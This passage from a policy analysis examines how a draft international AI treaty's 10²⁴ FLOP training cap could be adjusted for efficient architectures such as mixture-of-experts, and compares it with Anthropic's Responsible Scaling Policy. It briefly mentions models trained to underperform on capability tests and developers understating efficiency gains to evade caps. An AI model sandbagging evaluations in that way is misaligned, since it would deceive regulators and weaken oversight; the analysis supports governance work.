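The draft's articles on definitions, training and revision contain no multiplier for architecture. *Article IV* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, another version of the training rules, sets the same thresholds and has no multiplier either. No treaty or law in force appears to contain one. The closest thing in the draft is a rule about numerical precision. Developers must count the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so training with 8-bit numbers does not lower the count.

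The list of approved techniques partly substitutes for a multiplier. A developer could use an unlisted architecture only below 10²² FLOP, where it would need a compute-equivalent gain of 100 to match a dense model trained at the 10²⁴ limit. The estimates for mixture-of-experts models are far below 100, but the transformer's extrapolated gain over the LSTM, about 350 at this scale, would have been more than enough.

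### Converting the ban

Suppose the ban applied at 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, with a dense transformer as the reference architecture. The largest legal run, C, would then satisfy

C × EL(C) = 10²⁴

where EL is the efficiency leverage from the formula that Tian and colleagues fitted to mixture-of-experts models. For the design in the earlier worked example, with an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12, the formula reduces to

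log₁₀ EL = 0.101 × log₁₀ C − 1.359

Substituting this into the first equation gives 1.101 × log₁₀ C = 25.359, so C is about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and the gain is about 9.2. Dividing the cap by 11.5, the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP, would give 8.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is about 20% too low because the legal run is smaller than 10²⁴ FLOP and the gain grows with compute.

The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates of the gain. The last column gives how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take at full speed. A cluster of 16 H100s is the largest the draft leaves unmonitored, and MIRI's *Summary* compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

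| Estimate of the gain | Gain | Largest legal run (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 730 days |
| Li and colleagues, equal memory | 1.4 | 7.1 × 10²³ | 520 days |
| Constant gain assumed by Gundlach and colleagues | 2 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 365 days |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 32 large experts | 3.9 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 190 days |
| Tian and colleagues, small experts | 9.2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days |

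Replacing a gain of 2 with the fitted formula reduces the legal run by a factor of 4.6. Uncertainty about how fast the gain grows with compute has a much smaller effect. If the growth coefficient were 25% smaller or larger, with the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP unchanged, the legal run would be between 9 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. However, a run of this size would use about 20 times as much compute as Ling-mini-beta, the model Tian and colleagues trained to check the formula.

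A lower limit is also easier to break in secret. MIRI considers a 730-day training run unprecedentedly long and thinks someone might notice it. An 80-day run would be much easier to hide, although it would take longer in practice because chips don't run at full speed.

The conversion would make the draft much stricter than Scher and colleagues intended. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly because it is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, itself a mixture-of-experts model. Their limit allows a new mixture-of-experts model to use about a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. If the limit were 10²⁴ dense-equivalent FLOP, a model with the example design could use only about a thirtieth.

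To change the unit without changing the limit on this design, a regulator would have to raise the cap to 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A dense model could then legally use 1.15 × 10²⁵ raw FLOP, more than ten times as much as the draft allows. Any facility with permission for such a run would have enough chips to train a far more capable mixture-of-experts model. Inspectors can check a raw limit largely by monitoring chips, but to enforce an adjusted limit they would also have to confirm the architecture. The draft does give them access to the training code.

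The mixture-of-experts formula can't be used to convert the post-training limit, because Tian and colleagues fitted it to models trained from scratch. The relevant gain is from reasoning training, and its central estimate is near 10 but very uncertain. Such training can also take little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, based on the earlier estimate that it took about 1.9% as many operations as the model's pre-training. A developer could therefore give a pre-agreement model similar training without exceeding 10²³ FLOP, provided the inspectors approved the methods.

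### Estimating a gain before training

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly. It uses FLOP instead because a developer can calculate them before training, while nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it.

A hedonic adjustment brings this problem back. The imputation method needs the new model's capability score, which doesn't exist when the developer applies for permission to train it. The regulator would have to multiply the planned compute by a gain estimated from earlier models with the same architecture, but no such models exist for the first large model of a new kind.

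The agreement would make the regression easier in some ways. Inspectors would know the code, data and compute behind every legal run above 10²² FLOP, so they wouldn't need the rough outside estimates that Mertens and colleagues used for closed models. MIRI also expects that scaling laws would give more reliable predictions if the agreement stopped progress in algorithms and data. But all the larger models would use approved techniques, so the regulator would have almost no data on the new architectures that most need an adjustment.

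Governments could avoid the problem by adjusting the rules after each new measurement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that American companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. The government would measure the capabilities of the leading models, including unreleased ones, with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, then adjust the two minimums. It would not need an architecture factor because the score already reflects the architecture. A company might train its models to underperform on the tests, though AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. The approach is better suited to slowing AI down, which can tolerate some overshoot, than to a ban, because the government learns that a model is too capable only after a company has trained it.

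Measuring during training is a compromise. Under the draft, the technical body can ask for copies of an unfinished model and order the developer to pause. It could compare the model's loss with that of a dense model at a similar stage and stop the run if the gain were 15 instead of 9. The two models would need comparable training schedules, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes the loss drop quickly.

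### Choosing a factor without good evidence

The simplest rule is to use a factor of one until evidence supports a higher factor. Developers can predict how it will apply to them, and nobody has to defend a doubtful estimate. But the first large model with a new architecture would get the most lenient treatment, when regulators know least about it.

A cautious regulator could instead start with a high provisional factor and lower it later. If the factor is f and the true gain is g, the largest legal run has effective compute of g/f times the cap. The table shows the results for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming a constant gain.

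| Provisional factor | Effective compute if the true gain is 2 | Effective compute if the true gain is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 6.7 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 2 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ |

If the factor is too low, a developer can legally train a model well above the intended limit. The worst case in the table is a tenfold error, equivalent to about two years of progress at a threefold improvement a year. If the model is dangerous, correcting the factor afterwards may not help, particularly if the developer has published the weights.

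If the factor is too high, people lose the benefits of better models. MIRI acknowledges that limits set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". Developers would also have less reason to use efficient designs. But this error is easier to correct, because a developer can train a larger model once the regulator lowers the factor.

That is a good argument for caution, but it is weaker when the cap is already cautious. MIRI compares setting the threshold to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and it recommends a limit far below today's leading models. A regulator who also chose the highest plausible factor would allow for the same uncertainty twice. The plausible range is also wide, from 1.4 to about 350 for past architecture changes.

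The developer or the regulator could narrow the range with small paired runs, training the new architecture and a dense model at several budgets and calculating the gain at each. If the new design has the leverage in the worked example, training it with 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, along with dense models that match its loss, would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. That would cost about $7,000 at MIRI's rough price of a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding a pair at 10²² FLOP would raise the total to 9 × 10²² FLOP and the cost to about $90,000, mostly for the largest dense model. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation could complete all the runs in under three days, so even with time for tuning, the results might arrive before a 30-day emergency threshold expired.

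Paired runs would leave much less to extrapolate. Suppose they show a gain of 7.2 at 10²² FLOP. If the gain then stopped growing, the largest legal run under a dense-equivalent cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If it grew as fast as the transformer's gain over the LSTM, it would reach about 15, and the largest legal run would be 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. These limits differ by a factor of about two. Before the paired runs, just the choice between a gain of 2 and the fitted formula changed the limit by a factor of 4.6.

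The regulator would have to supervise the runs closely, because a developer under an adjusted cap would want the new architecture's gain to look small. Researchers who publish a new architecture usually have the opposite incentive. The developer could understate the gain by choosing poor training settings for the new model, which would be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake.

Small runs would also reveal little about reasoning training, which needs a base model that already solves some problems.

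The draft agreement also restricts research on methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for training, and a paired run tests whether a new architecture is such a method. The technical body would have to classify these tests as controlled research, which governments monitor, rather than prohibited research. It might also have to keep the results secret, since anyone who saw a published gain of 15 would know which design to copy. A developer that disputed its factor would then have trouble getting independent experts to check it.

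The remaining option is a separate limit in raw FLOP for each kind of model, such as 10²⁴ for dense models and 10²³ for mixture-of-experts models. Separate limits suit models with a new kind of output, but for mixture-of-experts models the regulator would need the same evidence to choose a limit as to choose a factor. The boundary between mixture-of-experts and dense models would also be arbitrary, because they differ by degree.

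For a new text architecture, a cautious factor combined with paired runs seems the best of these choices. The high starting value gives developers a reason to pay for the runs, and the regulator can lower it as results come in. But under the draft, a new factor would probably need approval from both the United States and China. If one country's developers depended more on the architecture, its government would have an obvious reason to veto the new factor.

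### Effective compute in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires a full assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities if effective compute has increased at least fourfold since the last model assessed this way, as measured by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. It also requires one after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no metric for their effect. The lack of a metric would also affect how a treaty treats reasoning training.

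Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets, including coding and science. It said that how to measure effective compute was an open research question and that it might replace the concept.

This was easier than adjusting a treaty limit. The baseline moved forward with each full assessment, so Anthropic never had to compare a new model with a much older one, and it had complete data on both models. Mistakes also had smaller consequences. If an estimate was wrong by a factor of two, the company would test after a twofold or an eightfold increase instead of a fourfold one.

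One clause came closer to a cap. If Anthropic had a model that required stronger security than the company could yet provide, it would not train another model of equal or greater capability, which it defined as having at least as much effective compute as the first. It would monitor the new model during pre-training and pause if the model reached that level. This is the same idea as checking an unfinished model under the draft agreement, except that one company does both the training and the measuring.

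Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, does not include the fourfold trigger. The company had rewritten the whole policy that February. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It does not define that phrase numerically.

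A related idea still appears in a footnote, but only to illustrate what doubling the rate of progress means. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, Anthropic calls the result a ninefold "effective scaleup". Progress at twice that rate would mean about an 81-fold scaleup in a year.

Anthropic does not explain in the policy's changelog why it dropped the trigger, so the change is only weak evidence that effective compute had proved too hard to measure. The changelog does explain why the company had earlier, in October 2024, removed a fixed sixfold buffer from its testing rules. Anthropic had concluded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer there should be between current models and a dangerous capability. A company can replace a number with its own judgement, but the United States and China would have more trouble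 agreeing on whether a rival's model was "significantly more capable".
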